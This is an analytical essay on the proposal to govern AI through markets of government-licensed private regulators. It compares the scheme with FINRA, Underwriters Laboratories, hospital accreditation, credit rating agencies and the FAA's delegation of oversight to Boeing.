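# Licensed private AI verifiers: the regulatory markets proposal and its precedents

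## What is a regulatory market, and what problem was it meant to solve?

In a regulatory market, a government sets the results that regulation must achieve and requires firms to buy regulation from one of several competing private regulators. The government licenses and regulates these private regulators, which may be companies or nonprofits. They work out how to achieve the required results, write requirements for the firms that hire them, check that the firms comply, and can penalize those that do not.

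*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) gives the fullest statement of the idea as it applies to artificial intelligence. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar and economist at Johns Hopkins University. Jack Clark works at Anthropic, an AI company that the scheme would regulate. Several later plans and laws draw on their proposal, under which governments would authorize private bodies to check AI developers. Such a body can be called a licensed verifier, though recent US bills and laws call it an independent verification organization, or IVO.

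Dean Ball, a policy researcher, applied the idea to frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) names the "Regulatory Markets" paper, then a preprint, as one of the largest inspirations for his plan. His plan also has private bodies compete with one another under government authorization. But developers would opt in, in return for protection from some lawsuits, whereas Hadfield and Clark would make buying regulation compulsory.

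### Where the idea came from

Hadfield set out the general model in her 2017 book *Rules for a Flat World*, about the strain a global economy puts on law. She and Clark, then at OpenAI, applied it to AI in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield 2020), a preprint first released in December 2019. It described the three actors (governments, private regulators and the firms they regulate, or "targets") in terms that have barely changed since. In April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, they posted a rewritten paper under a new title, and the law journal *Jurimetrics* published the final version in 2026. Most of the rewriting was in the case for the model, which includes a survey of AI regulation around the world, a diagnosis of what that regulation lacks, and an example about frontier models.

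Much of the design of regulatory markets predates the proposal. Traditional regulation prescribes conduct in detail, and regulatory theorists have looked for alternatives for some decades. One is outcome-based regulation, in which the rules set a required result and the firm chooses how to achieve it. Another is enforced self-regulation, in which each firm must assess its own risks and write a plan for managing them, which the government or an outside certifier sometimes approves. Kenneth Abbott, David Levi-Faur and Duncan Snidal then drew attention to intermediaries with their regulator-intermediary-target model. In this model, a regulator acts on a firm through a third party, such as an auditor, a certification company or a campaigning organization, because it has skills or access that the regulator lacks.

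Hadfield and Clark combine these approaches but change two of them. Government still sets the outcome, but an independent regulator chooses the method instead of the regulated firm. They also want the intermediary to do more than apply its existing skills. They propose a market to attract money and engineers to invent "regulatory technologies", which are tools that monitor or even directly shape what AI systems do. They share the premise of enforced self-regulation that industry knows things government does not. They think most Western AI rules are already of this type, but that none is yet strong enough.

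### The technical deficit and the democratic deficit

Hadfield and Clark explain that weakness with two terms. The first, "technical deficit", means that governments lack the means to turn public goals into technical requirements for AI. They compare this with Canadian toy safety rules, under which a doll fails if its fabric, held at 45 degrees, ignites within one second of touching a flame and the flame then travels 127 millimeters in seven seconds or less. A manufacturer can test for that, but nobody has written an equivalent requirement for a "fair" or "robust" AI system. Fairness is especially hard to specify because it has several statistical measures, and no system can satisfy them all.

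The argument against leaving this work to a government agency is partly about money. Clark and Hadfield compare the total 2017 spending of the US National Science Foundation, about $6 billion, with the $16.5 billion that Google's parent company alone spent on research and development that year. Hadfield and Clark add that hiring better engineers would not be enough, because public employers do not reward people for taking the risks that new technology needs. They give little evidence for this, and their own survey includes a case that counts against it. In China, a state standards committee has already turned general rules on generative AI into numbers: a model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set that it should answer. The committee did this quickly and without a market. Hadfield and Clark reply that the effect on the cost and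 quality of AI systems is unknown, and that the Chinese state can see inside companies in ways that Western governments cannot. Both points are fair, but they narrow the claim, because the lack of technical capacity now seems to be a problem mainly for governments that must regulate firms from outside.

Western governments have mostly left the technical detail to industry standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). This creates a democratic deficit, meaning that private actors who do not answer to the public make value-laden choices on its behalf. Most members of ISO's technical committees are company employees. The resulting standards are private property. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for the fourteen AI standards ISO had produced by mid-2022, and had to agree not to share them.

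They argue that opening up the committees would not remove the problem. When the Franklin Institute, a private body, developed safety standards for steam boilers in 1836, no vote was necessary because everyone agreed that riverboat boilers should not explode. An ISO report on bias in AI, by contrast, offers statistical measures for something that courts and legislatures settle by arguing about what discrimination is. Standards bodies have not fixed the technical deficit either. ISO's main standard for managing AI requires a company to adopt objectives such as fairness and document its progress, but lets the company decide what those objectives demand. AI developers' own safety teams have the technical skill, but they apply it to criteria that their managers choose.

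### How the market would work

The proposed remedy is to split the task. Elected governments make the value choices by setting outcomes, and a competitive industry supplies the technique.

Both versions of the paper use self-driving cars as one example. The government first sets an outcome, which can be a number, such as a maximum accident rate, or a principle, such as maintaining public confidence in road safety. It then invites private regulators to apply for licenses and grants them to several that show their approaches can deliver the outcome. The law requires every car company to contract with a licensed regulator of its choice. The regulator's authority comes from that contract and from the government's permission to impose requirements and collect fines. One regulator might require access to data from its clients' vehicles and use machine learning to spot risky driving, while another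 might write conventional rules and send inspectors.

The government then monitors results by tracking accidents and checking whether a particular regulator's clients account for too many of them. If they do, it can attach conditions to that regulator's license, or suspend or revoke the license. It also oversees the market itself, for instance by capping any one regulator's market share or making it easy for firms to switch regulators. In the preprint, Clark and Hadfield suggest requiring regulators to hand over a departing client's test results so the client doesn't have to start again.

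In Hadfield and Clark's scheme, private regulators compete for clients on cost and efficiency, but not on how far they achieve public goals. A car company pays for regulation because the law forces it to, so if strictness were negotiable, it would have good reason to choose the most lenient regulator. Regulators would then win business by demanding less, a pattern known as a race to the bottom. Licensing is meant to prevent this by holding all regulators to the same outcome, so that one can undercut another only by reaching that outcome more cheaply or with less disruption to the client. Clark and Hadfield leave some room to reward regulators that exceed the minimum, through public reports on their performance or temporary exclusive rights to part of the market.

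This approach depends on the government being able to measure outcomes. Accidents are frequent enough to count, and police and insurers record them. Where the government cannot observe the outcome, it cannot tell a cheap regulator from a lax one, and preventing a race to the bottom depends on how well it guesses.

### Bioweapons and facial recognition

Hadfield and Clark's example for frontier models belongs to that harder category. It concerns red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to see whether they can make it produce something harmful, in this case help with making biological weapons. The government would announce a date by which every developer of a frontier model must have a paid contract with a licensed red-teaming company. A group of experts would decide who gets a license. At first they would apply a general principle, roughly that the company's work must justify high confidence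 that the best available attacks on a model would not make non-state actors more able to produce listed toxins. The experts would decide what "high confidence" means, issue guidance, judge the first applicants and review license holders often. They would add more specific requirements or metrics with experience. Early versions of such suppliers already exist. Developers have brought in the nonprofits METR and Apollo Research, and in 2023 Anthropic hired the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific to study biological risks. Hadfield and Clark expect that a legal obligation to buy red-teaming would bring such groups investment or larger donations.

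Hadfield and Clark describe this as oversight of outcomes. That description seems generous, because the desired outcome is that an event never happens, so the experts would in practice be judging the quality of the red-teamers' methods. This may well be worth doing, but it is closer to checking a laboratory's competence than to counting road accidents, and it returns much of the technical burden to the government.

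The other example shows how a regulatory market might cross borders. Governments disagree about what is fair or safe, and are unlikely to agree on one set of AI rules. Hadfield and Clark imagine seven private regulators that check whether facial recognition works comparably well for different demographic groups. The regulators use three different methods among them, and three countries each license the regulators whose methods they trust.

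| Private regulators | Method | Canada | Japan | United Arab Emirates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | Audit the training data | Licensed | Licensed | Not licensed |
| 4, 5 and 6 | Run statistical tests on the system's results | Licensed | Licensed | Licensed |
| 7 | Put test cases before human panels, like juries | Licensed | Not licensed | Licensed |

A company that hires Regulator 1 can sell in Canada and Japan. One that hires Regulator 4 can sell in all three countries, though it may have to meet a different demographic target in each. A client of Regulator 7 must give up Japan or pay for a second regulator. Each country keeps its own goals, and companies deal with one or two regulators instead of a separate regime for every market. Poorer countries can also rely on vetting that richer ones have paid for. But companies that want to sell globally would presumably go to Regulators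 4, 5 and 6, and the variety of methods that the market was meant to encourage could shrink to those that the most selective large countries accept. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge part of this problem when they say that companies in their example might press Japan to license Regulator 7.

### How to pay a private regulator

Fees from the regulated firms would cover at least part of the cost of a regulatory market, but fees alone might not induce private regulators to do good work. In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) studied what a government might add to the fees. They used evolutionary game theory, a branch of mathematics in which players gradually copy the strategies that earn others the most. The model's numbers are assumed, and no field evidence supports it.

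The model has two populations, 50 private regulators and 50 AI companies, with a government outside the game that sets the payments. A regulator can be high-quality, which costs it one unit and lets it catch an unsafe company 60% of the time in the main setting, or low-quality, and catch none. Each company sees which kind of regulator it faces before it acts, and can be always safe, always unsafe, or safe only when the regulator is high-quality.

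The companies are racing for a prize. Skipping precautions makes a company one and a half times as fast but carries a 60% risk of disaster. By the paper's payoff formulas, two careful companies can expect about 49 units each, but a company that skips precautions against a careful rival can expect 60. If both skip them, each can expect 30. Competition therefore pushes both companies toward a result that is worse for both. A high-quality regulator slows the companies it catches to half the safe speed. This lowers the expected payoff from skipping precautions against a careful rival to about 44, so caution becomes the better choice.

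Bova and colleagues compare two ways for a government to get regulators to bear the cost of regulating well. Under "bounty" incentives, the government pays a regulator for each unsafe company it catches. Under "vigilant" incentives, the government pays every regulator but takes the money back from any that fails to catch an unsafe company. With a payment of 1.2 units, a regulator's net earnings are as follows:

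| Behavior of the companies | Bounty, high-quality | Bounty, low-quality | Vigilant, high-quality | Vigilant, low-quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a high-quality regulator | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The bottom row is the most important. A good regulator deters its clients from cutting corners, so it catches nobody and collects no bounty, however large the bounty is. Regulators learn to stop investing in quality, and the companies go back to cutting corners. Vigilant incentives pay a good regulator for deterring unsafe behavior, while a bad one forfeits the payment. In general the payment *g* must satisfy *g* > (*r*<sub>L</sub> − *r*<sub>H</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>L</sub>²), where *r*<sub>L</sub> and *r*<sub>H</sub> are the profits of low-quality and high-quality regulators before any payment and *p*<sub>L</sub>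 is the chance that a low-quality regulator catches an unsafe company. If that chance is zero, the payment need only exceed the extra cost of doing the job well.

The practical advice is to pay private regulators for keeping watch and to take the money back when they miss something. This is only a partial solution, because in the top row, where companies are safe regardless, a lazy regulator earns more than a diligent one, so standards can slip and unsafe behavior can return. Very large payments cause the opposite problem by keeping regulators strict with companies even where the risks are small.

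Bova and colleagues also find that a regulatory market balances safety against needless restriction better than a government regulator with the same detection rate. That result depends a good deal on the assumption that the government regulator never eases off, whereas private ones stop investing where it is unprofitable. More importantly for policy, the model also assumes that the government can discover the unsafe companies that the private regulator missed, which it must do to claw money back. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that vigilant incentives require a government able to monitor AI companies independently. They call their evidence "tentative" and leave collusion between regulators and companies out of the model.

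### What the authors concede

Hadfield and Clark list limits on where regulatory markets would work, and these are serious for frontier AI, which has few developers. If only two or three companies develop a given kind of AI, there is not enough business to support several competing regulators, each with multiple clients and at risk of losing them. Another advantage of the model is that a government could supervise five or ten regulators instead of a thousand companies, but this would not reduce the government's work if there were only a handful of companies.

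Another problem is regulatory capture, in which an overseer comes to serve the firms it oversees. Government agencies already suffer from it, and a regulatory market adds private regulators that depend on the firms they regulate for income. Hadfield and Clark see a risk that these regulators and their clients will cooperate to cheat on the government's goals. They hope rival regulators will expose cheating, but their main safeguard is a government that checks results and is willing to withdraw licenses, and they write that the model "cannot fix a lack of political will".

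Fees can pay for the private regulators' work in a regulatory market, but public money must still fund the officials who audit them. Hadfield and Clark cite the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and the oversight of Boeing before the 737 MAX crashes as warnings of what happens when governments delegate regulation and then fail to supervise it.

Those officials have to understand the technology, so the proposal reduces but does not remove one of the problems that motivated it, the difficulty of hiring experts into government. Hadfield's more recent writing puts more emphasis on the government's role. Hadfield and Freedman argue in *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance* that some functions can be performed only by government. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) presents regulatory markets alongside a national registry,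 in which developers would confidentially disclose the size of their most advanced models, the data behind them, the tests they have run and the dangers they know of. Without this information, a government would struggle to specify the outcomes it wants, and even more to judge whether a private regulator has achieved them.

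## What do FINRA, Underwriters Laboratories and accreditation bodies show?

Private bodies already check firms under government authority in stockbroking, electrical safety and hospital care. None of these arrangements is a full regulatory market, but each has some parts of one. They differ most in how much competition they allow and in who can overrule the private body.

| | FINRA (stockbrokers) | Product testing laboratories, such as UL | Certifiers under ISO rules | Hospital accreditors |
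|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rules? | FINRA, with the approval of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Standards bodies; the federal workplace safety agency (OSHA) decides which standards count | ISO committees | The accreditors, who must at least match Medicare's requirements |
| Who pays? | Member firms | Manufacturers | The firms seeking certificates | Hospitals |
| Why do firms comply? | Almost no broker can legally operate outside FINRA | Workplace rules, local codes, insurers and retailers | Customers, and sometimes the law | Accreditation opens the way to Medicare payments |
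| Who oversees the overseer? | The SEC and the courts | OSHA, for workplace products | Accreditation bodies, which review one another | The federal Medicare agency |
| Is there competition? | Almost none | Yes, among about 20 laboratories | Yes among certifiers, little among accreditors | Some, with one dominant body |

### FINRA and the limits of private power

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a self-regulatory organization, a private membership body that makes and enforces rules for its own industry. Its members are broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves. FINRA inspects them and can fine or expel them. In the Maloney Act of 1938, Congress invited brokers to form associations that would police their own members under the SEC's supervision. The Act allowed for several associations, but only one ever registered to cover the industry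 as a whole. That association became FINRA in 2007, when it merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange.

Brokers could at first choose whether to join FINRA's predecessor, and from the mid-1960s the SEC directly regulated firms that stayed out. Congress ended that program in 1983 and required nearly all broker-dealers to join. The SEC must approve most of FINRA's rules before they take effect, and a firm that FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. FINRA is good evidence that a private body funded by its members can regulate a whole industry, but it offers little evidence about competing regulators because it has no real competitor.

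In their 2019 preprint, Clark and Hadfield name FINRA and bar associations as examples of private bodies that regulate their members on government's behalf. They do not offer these bodies as a model, and they object that self-regulation is, by definition, not formally subject to accountable oversight. That objection fits a voluntary industry code much better than FINRA, which can hardly change a rule without a federal agency's consent.

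That consent also matters for constitutional reasons. Under the US private nondelegation doctrine, Congress may not give government power to a private body that nobody in government supervises. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers set wages and hours for their competitors. Four years later it upheld a revised scheme in which the industry's boards could only propose prices and a government commission decided. Since then, the dispute has mostly been over how much supervision is enough.

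Alpine Securities, a broker-dealer in Salt Lake City, has challenged FINRA's authority in court on constitutional grounds. According to AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*, a FINRA panel found in March 2022 that the firm had misused customers' money and charged unfair prices. The panel barred Alpine from the industry, imposed a cease-and-desist order on it and required restitution of over $2.3 million. Alpine appealed within FINRA, and in October 2022 it also sued. While the appeal was pending, FINRA concluded that Alpine had violated the cease-and-desist order more than 35,000 times and began an expedited proceeding to expel it.

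FINRA's expedited process was legally vulnerable because an expulsion could take effect before the SEC had reviewed it. In November 2024 the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit held that Alpine would probably succeed in arguing that this violated the nondelegation doctrine. Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024) explains that the court's injunction was limited to stopping FINRA from putting an expulsion of Alpine into effect before SEC review. FINRA then changed its rules to require SEC review before any expedited expulsion takes effect.

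The wider challenge has so far failed. The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's case in June 2025. The Trump administration had opposed a hearing, but it did not defend FINRA's structure, as the law firm Quinn Emanuel notes in *FINRA Under Fire*. The administration argued only that a dispute over a preliminary injunction was a poor case for deciding such large questions. In April 2026 Judge Beryl Howell of the federal district court in Washington dismissed the whole suit. AltsWire reports that she ruled for FINRA on seven of the eight counts and found she lacked jurisdiction over the last. She held that FINRA is a private entity, so the president need not appoint its officers, and that it is lawful because it is always subordinate to the SEC. Alpine planned to appeal, according to Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality*. Other challenges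 to FINRA's powers are in the courts.

FINRA won because the SEC supervises it so closely, which makes the case an awkward precedent for AI. In a regulatory market, the government would not approve each requirement that a private regulator imposes, so a regulator with power to fine its clients would have less government supervision than FINRA has. Defenders of the model could answer that a firm chooses its regulator and signs a contract with it, though the law would still force the firm to choose one. No court has ruled on such a scheme. After *Alpine*, the safest design is probably for the private body to report what it finds and for a government agency to decide whether to shut a developer out of the market.

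### Underwriters Laboratories and its competitors

Underwriters Laboratories (UL) began with fire insurers, who paid for the damage when badly installed wiring caused fires. In 1893, when electric light was new, they sent William Merrill, a young electrical engineer, to inspect the wiring at the Chicago World's Fair. Merrill persuaded them to fund a laboratory, which opened in 1894. It tested products, published standards for them and let manufacturers put its mark on products that passed.

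No law required the UL mark at first. Insurers wanted it on the equipment in buildings they covered, local electrical codes came to require equipment tested by a recognized laboratory, and many retailers would not stock goods without the mark. A manufacturer could refuse to deal with UL but would then have trouble selling its products.

The government later made certification compulsory for workplace electrical equipment, and only after that opened it to competing laboratories. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), founded in 1971, required employers to use approved electrical equipment, and its early rules named UL and one other laboratory, Factory Mutual. A rival laboratory sued, and in 1988 OSHA replaced the named laboratories with a general program for recognizing laboratories, called Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratories. To be recognized, a laboratory must show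 that it can test to particular standards, that it inspects factories after certifying their products, and that it is independent of the manufacturers and of the employers who buy from them. OSHA audits the laboratories and can withdraw recognition. About 20 are now recognized, and OSHA accepts any of their marks.

This is the closest precedent for a market of licensed verifiers. The laboratories compete for manufacturers' business on price, speed and service, while OSHA decides which test standards are acceptable. That limits how much a laboratory can compete by being lenient, since a product either passes the written test or fails it. The audits matter because a laboratory can still run the test carelessly.

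Private regulators in a regulatory market would choose their own methods, but OSHA's laboratories don't, so the program can't show whether competition produces better methods. It does show that a government can license many private testers once there are settled tests for them to run. In electrical safety, people worked out those tests from a century of fires and insurance claims. Hadfield and Clark point to support from Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, who in a 2024 newspaper essay called for a market in AI testing companies. Such companies would resemble OSHA's laboratories, but much of the science needed to test AI doesn't exist yet.

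UL's own work on AI reflects this gap. UL 4600, first published in 2020, is its standard for autonomous products, including self-driving vehicles. A developer following the standard writes a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the product is acceptably safe. The standard lists the hazards and failures the argument should address, but it sets no pass mark for driving performance and does not cover ethical questions about the product's behavior. An assessor can therefore check whether the argument is complete and well supported, but has no numerical limit for the vehicle's performance like the one a laboratory uses for a toaster's temperature.

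Insurers once paid for UL, but manufacturers now pay for its testing. The testing business, UL Solutions, has been a listed company since 2024, and a separate nonprofit writes the standards.

### Who checks the checkers?

ISO publishes separate standards for three levels of checking. A certifier audits a firm and attests that it meets a standard. An accreditation body assesses the certifier and attests that it is competent and impartial. Accreditation bodies from different countries review one another so that people in one country can rely on certificates issued in another.

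The chain of accreditation already reaches AI developers. ISO/IEC 42001 is ISO's main standard for managing AI, and in 2025 ISO added ISO/IEC 42006 for the bodies that audit against it. In January 2025 Anthropic announced that the certification firm Schellman had certified its AI management system. Schellman is accredited by the ANSI National Accreditation Board, a US accreditor, so an outsider can trace both who certified Anthropic and who accredited the certifier. The certificate provides only modest assurance, however, because the standard lets a company set its own objectives. More layers of oversight make a competent audit more likely, but they cannot make the standard stricter.

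Governments often attach legal consequences to such chains. The European Union's AI Act lets most providers of high-risk systems certify their own compliance but requires some to use an outside body that a member state has approved. In their preprint, Clark and Hadfield cite an older case, the private certifiers that oversee medical device quality, as among the more hopeful examples of mixed public and private regulation.

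Hospital accreditation in the United States provides unusually good evidence of what happens when someone checks a private inspector's work. Medical and hospital associations founded the body now called the Joint Commission in 1951. When Congress created Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older people, in 1965, the law named the commission and treated hospitals it accredited as meeting Medicare's health and safety conditions. Hospitals pay the commission for its inspections. They could instead have a state agency inspect them on Medicare's behalf for free, but most choose accreditation.

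The Medicare agency also sends state inspectors to a sample of accredited hospitals within about two months of the commission's visit. In July 2004 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, compared the two sets of findings in *CMS Needs Additional Authority to Adequately Oversee Patient Safety in Hospitals*. State inspectors found that 157 of the 500 hospitals sampled between 2000 and 2002, or 31%, failed at least one of Medicare's conditions. The commission had reported no such failure in 123 of those hospitals, or 78%. It missed 167 of the 241 individual failures.

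The comparison left out problems that had probably arisen after the commission's visit, so timing does not easily explain the failures it missed. However, the 241 failures were only about 2% of the roughly 11,000 conditions that the state inspectors checked, and the commission found some problems that they missed. Two competent teams will never produce identical lists. Still, the commission missed more than two thirds of the serious failures that the state inspectors found, so its record is weak support for letting its judgment replace the government's.

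GAO was as concerned about the law as about the inspections. Because Congress had named the commission in the statute, the Medicare agency could not restrict or withdraw its authority over hospitals, as it could with other accreditors. The commission switched to unannounced inspections in 2006. In 2008 Congress removed the commission's special status, and the agency approved a new competitor, DNV. From July 2010 the commission had to apply for approval and renew it like its competitors. After these changes, the government could credibly threaten to restrict or withdraw the commission's authority, but hospitals still paid their own inspectors, which creates conflicts of interest.

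The re-inspections are the part most worth copying for AI, because without them nobody would have had the 78% figure. A government that licensed AI verifiers could likewise retest a sample of the models they had passed, but it would need its own testers, with access to those models and enough skill to find what a verifier had missed.

### Is an AI model like a steam boiler?

The precedents mostly concern harms that everyone wants to avoid, such as electrical fires and infected wounds. Hadfield and Clark include the Franklin Institute's boiler standards in this group and contrast them with AI standards, which settle disputed questions about values.

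The history of boiler regulation is messier than Hadfield and Clark's account of it. As the historian John G. Burke recounted in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power* (1966), the Franklin Institute did its research with money from the US Treasury and proposed a law along with its findings. Congress passed a weak law in 1838, and steamboats kept exploding. It did not set up a serious inspection system until 1852. That system included pressure tests, a maximum pressure and licensed engineers, and Congress adopted it over objections that it invaded boat owners' rights. Everyone agreed on the goal, but they disagreed for years about how much to spend on it and whom to compel. Engineers supplied the technique, but it took an elected legislature to make owners use it. This history supports Hadfield and Clark's division of labor better than their own account does, but it weakens their distinction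 between technical and political standards.

In *Taking Standards Seriously*, Mueller and Yoo (2025) argue the opposite, that most AI governance should be left to voluntary standards that private bodies set by consensus. They call this approach "second-best". A perfect system would be expert, fast and democratic, but those aims conflict, so they think private standards should be compared with government regulation as it actually works. They argue that private standards draw on better expertise, adapt faster and cross borders more easily. They cite, for example, the EU's AI Act, whose drafters had planned for systems with a single use and had to rework the bill after ChatGPT appeared.

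Mueller and Yoo accept that standards contain value judgments, since a benchmark for bias, for example, implies a view about how much risk of discrimination is acceptable. They propose a better process, with open meetings, published reasoning, financial help for groups that cannot afford to take part, and rules that stop any one interest from dominating. The process matters because a standards body can reach "consensus" without everyone agreeing. In their example, civil society groups hold 15% of the seats and mostly object to a proposal, but it can still pass if nearly everyone else supports it and the objections have had a genuine hearing. They suggest requiring consensus within each group separately, which would give civil society a veto.

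That would be a real improvement, and ISO falls far short of it. Mueller and Yoo criticize ISO for making outsiders take part through national bodies and for charging for its standards. But even a more inclusive committee would be unelected, so the democratic deficit would remain. Mueller and Yoo compare private standards mainly with traditional regulation and do not consider regulatory markets at any length, so their argument weakens that model less than it first appears to.

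Their case is also weaker on compliance. Firms adopt a standard for connecting devices because they gain from being compatible. Mueller and Yoo concede that a standard against algorithmic bias may bring costs and no quick return, but they rely on bad publicity, lawsuits and the threat of regulation to make firms adopt it anyway. The precedents suggest that those pressures need to be strong. UL's mark spread when insurers, retailers and local authorities asked for it, and hospitals seek accreditation because it helps them get Medicare money. Congress eventually stopped relying on brokers to join a private regulator voluntarily.

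Another way around the problem of values is to limit private bodies to preventing physical injury and loss of property, and leave discrimination, speech and privacy to courts and legislatures. Almost nobody wants AI systems to help poison people or shut down a power grid. Hadfield and Clark concede much of this, writing that engineers are probably the right people to set standards that keep self-driving cars from randomly losing control. They also give the example of DO-178C, a detailed standard from the private nonprofit RTCA, which US aviation regulators accept as one way for makers of aircraft software to show that they comply with safety rules.

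This reply seems to me mostly right about goals, and it brings AI much closer to the cases where private checking has worked. But disagreement remains about how far to pursue those goals. A model that refuses every question about dangerous viruses is safer but less useful to people who develop vaccines. Someone has to decide how many legitimate researchers it may turn away to stop one poisoner, and whether a developer may publish a model whose safeguards others can remove. These choices about acceptable risk affect people outside the industry.

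Mueller and Yoo raise another problem, which narrowing the scope does not solve. Rules that set a required result work well for something like air pollution, where a regulator can measure emissions, but they doubt that AI's risks can be reduced to such simple measures. The bioweapons example supports their doubt, because experts would have to decide what "high confidence" means. In 1852 Congress could give boiler inspectors a maximum pressure in pounds per square inch, but nobody yet has an equivalent figure for a frontier model.

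## How well do private overseers work when the firms they check pay them?

Private inspectors usually work for the firms they inspect. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, wrote that in every market they knew of, the audited firm hired its auditor directly. Inspectors hired this way are tempted to hide bad news because reporting it can lose them business. Private regulators in a regulatory market would face the same temptation.

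In their 2019 preprint, Clark and Hadfield examined four cases in which governments had relied on private overseers. They counted credit rating agencies and Boeing's certification of its own aircraft as failures. They were more hopeful about the oversight of medical devices and of lawyers in England and Wales. The device program has since grown considerably, but the main regulator of English lawyers has had a serious failure.

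### Credit rating agencies

A credit rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay a bond, on a scale with AAA at the top. John Moody began rating railroad bonds in 1909, and investors paid for the ratings. US regulators first relied on ratings in the 1930s, when they barred banks from buying bonds rated below BBB. In the 1970s the SEC tied the capital a broker must hold to the ratings of the bonds it owned, and counted only ratings from agencies the SEC had recognized. Regulators of banks, insurers and pension funds adopted similar rules. A borrower that wanted to sell bonds to large institutions then needed a recognized agency's rating, whether or not investors trusted it. The legal scholar Frank Partnoy says these borrowers were buying a "regulatory license".

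The agencies also began to charge bond issuers instead of investors, Moody's in 1970 and S&P in 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, used that gap to compare the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While investors still paid S&P, its ratings were lower than Moody's. After S&P switched, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds with higher expected fees or lower credit quality, where the conflict of interest was stronger.

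Higher ratings are not necessarily less accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* raises the possibility that issuers share more private information with an agency they have hired. The Progressive Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, defends the system partly by arguing that ratings ranked securities correctly even in the mortgage markets behind the 2008 crisis, where lower-rated securities defaulted more often over ten years. But an agency can rank securities correctly and still rate all of them too high, and financial rules depend on the rating itself. The commission that investigated the crisis for Congress found that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's rated AAA in 2006 later lost that rating.

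Lack of skill does not fully explain such mistakes. Duflo and colleagues cite research by Griffin and Tang on one agency's ratings of collateralized debt obligations, securities built from pools of other debts. The agency's internal surveillance team judged these securities more accurately than the team that dealt with the business side, and the gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades.

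Credit rating agencies had little to lose by being wrong. The SEC shielded recognized agencies from some investor lawsuits, and courts accepted that ratings were opinions protected as free speech. When the SEC first recognized the agencies, it did not directly oversee them. A 2006 law gave it some powers but barred it from regulating the substance of ratings or the methods used to produce them.

After the crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created an SEC office to examine each rating agency every year, and removed the agencies' protection against lawsuits. The agencies then refused to let issuers quote their ratings in the sales documents for new bonds. SEC rules required those documents to include ratings for many asset-backed bonds, so the refusal threatened to shut down that market. The SEC's staff quickly agreed not to enforce the requirement, and the agencies kept much of their protection.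 The yearly examinations continue, and the SEC's *Office of Credit Ratings Reports and Studies* lists a staff report from April 2026. In 2019 Clark and Hadfield complained that the published summaries did not name the agencies that had broken the rules.

The 2010 standoff helps explain why the SEC cannot credibly threaten to withdraw a large agency's approval. So many rules and contracts refer to ratings that a ban would hurt the investors it was meant to protect. There are also few replacements. Egan-Jones, a small rival, cites SEC figures showing that S&P accounts for 50% of all ratings and Moody's for 31.7%.

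Competition between credit rating agencies has not reliably raised standards. Clark and Hadfield cite a study by Baghai and Becker, which found that after errors forced S&P to withdraw some ratings of commercial mortgage bonds, it won back business by rating more generously than its competitors. In 2015 S&P agreed, in a settlement with the SEC, to stop rating one common type of these bonds for a year. Such a narrow ban was possible because other agencies could rate the bonds in the meantime.

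### Boeing and the FAA

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an airliner's design before the plane can carry passengers, but the agency has long delegated much of the checking. It used to appoint individual engineers who were on the manufacturer's payroll but reported to the FAA. Under a later program, Organization Designation Authorization, the FAA authorizes a unit inside the company to do this checking, and the company selects and manages the unit's staff. Boeing was therefore closer to regulating itself than to hiring an outside inspector under this arrangement.

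Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, a faulty sensor led a flight-control program called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. According to press reports that Clark and Hadfield cite, Boeing managers discouraged employees from reporting safety problems they had found in the software. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Hadfield and Clark cite Boeing's 2024 agreement to plead guilty to a felony, but a judge rejected that agreement and, in November 2025, dismissed the case at the government's request.

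The Transportation Department's inspector general had warned about weak oversight for years. In 2011 he reported 45 instances, drawn from FAA audits between 2005 and 2008, in which the agency had failed to catch faults in the certification of safety systems. For one new engine component, there was no evidence that anyone had run critical tests. In 2012 he confirmed complaints that FAA managers had overruled staff who tried to hold Boeing to account, including staff who wanted to remove an administrator of Boeing's unit.

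A 2015 report found that one FAA inspector was responsible for nearly 400 manufacturing staff who did work on the agency's behalf, and had reviewed the work of only 9 of them in a year. The FAA had a model for deciding how many inspectors each office needed, but the model left out the office that oversaw Boeing.

Clark and Hadfield propose giving such work to independent companies instead. They imagine a manufacturer spinning out its safety staff as a start-up that the FAA would license and oversee. The engineers would no longer take orders from managers who wanted the plane approved quickly. But Boeing is the only US maker of large airliners, so the start-up might depend on one customer for most of its income. The FAA would also still need competent inspectors to check the start-up's work.

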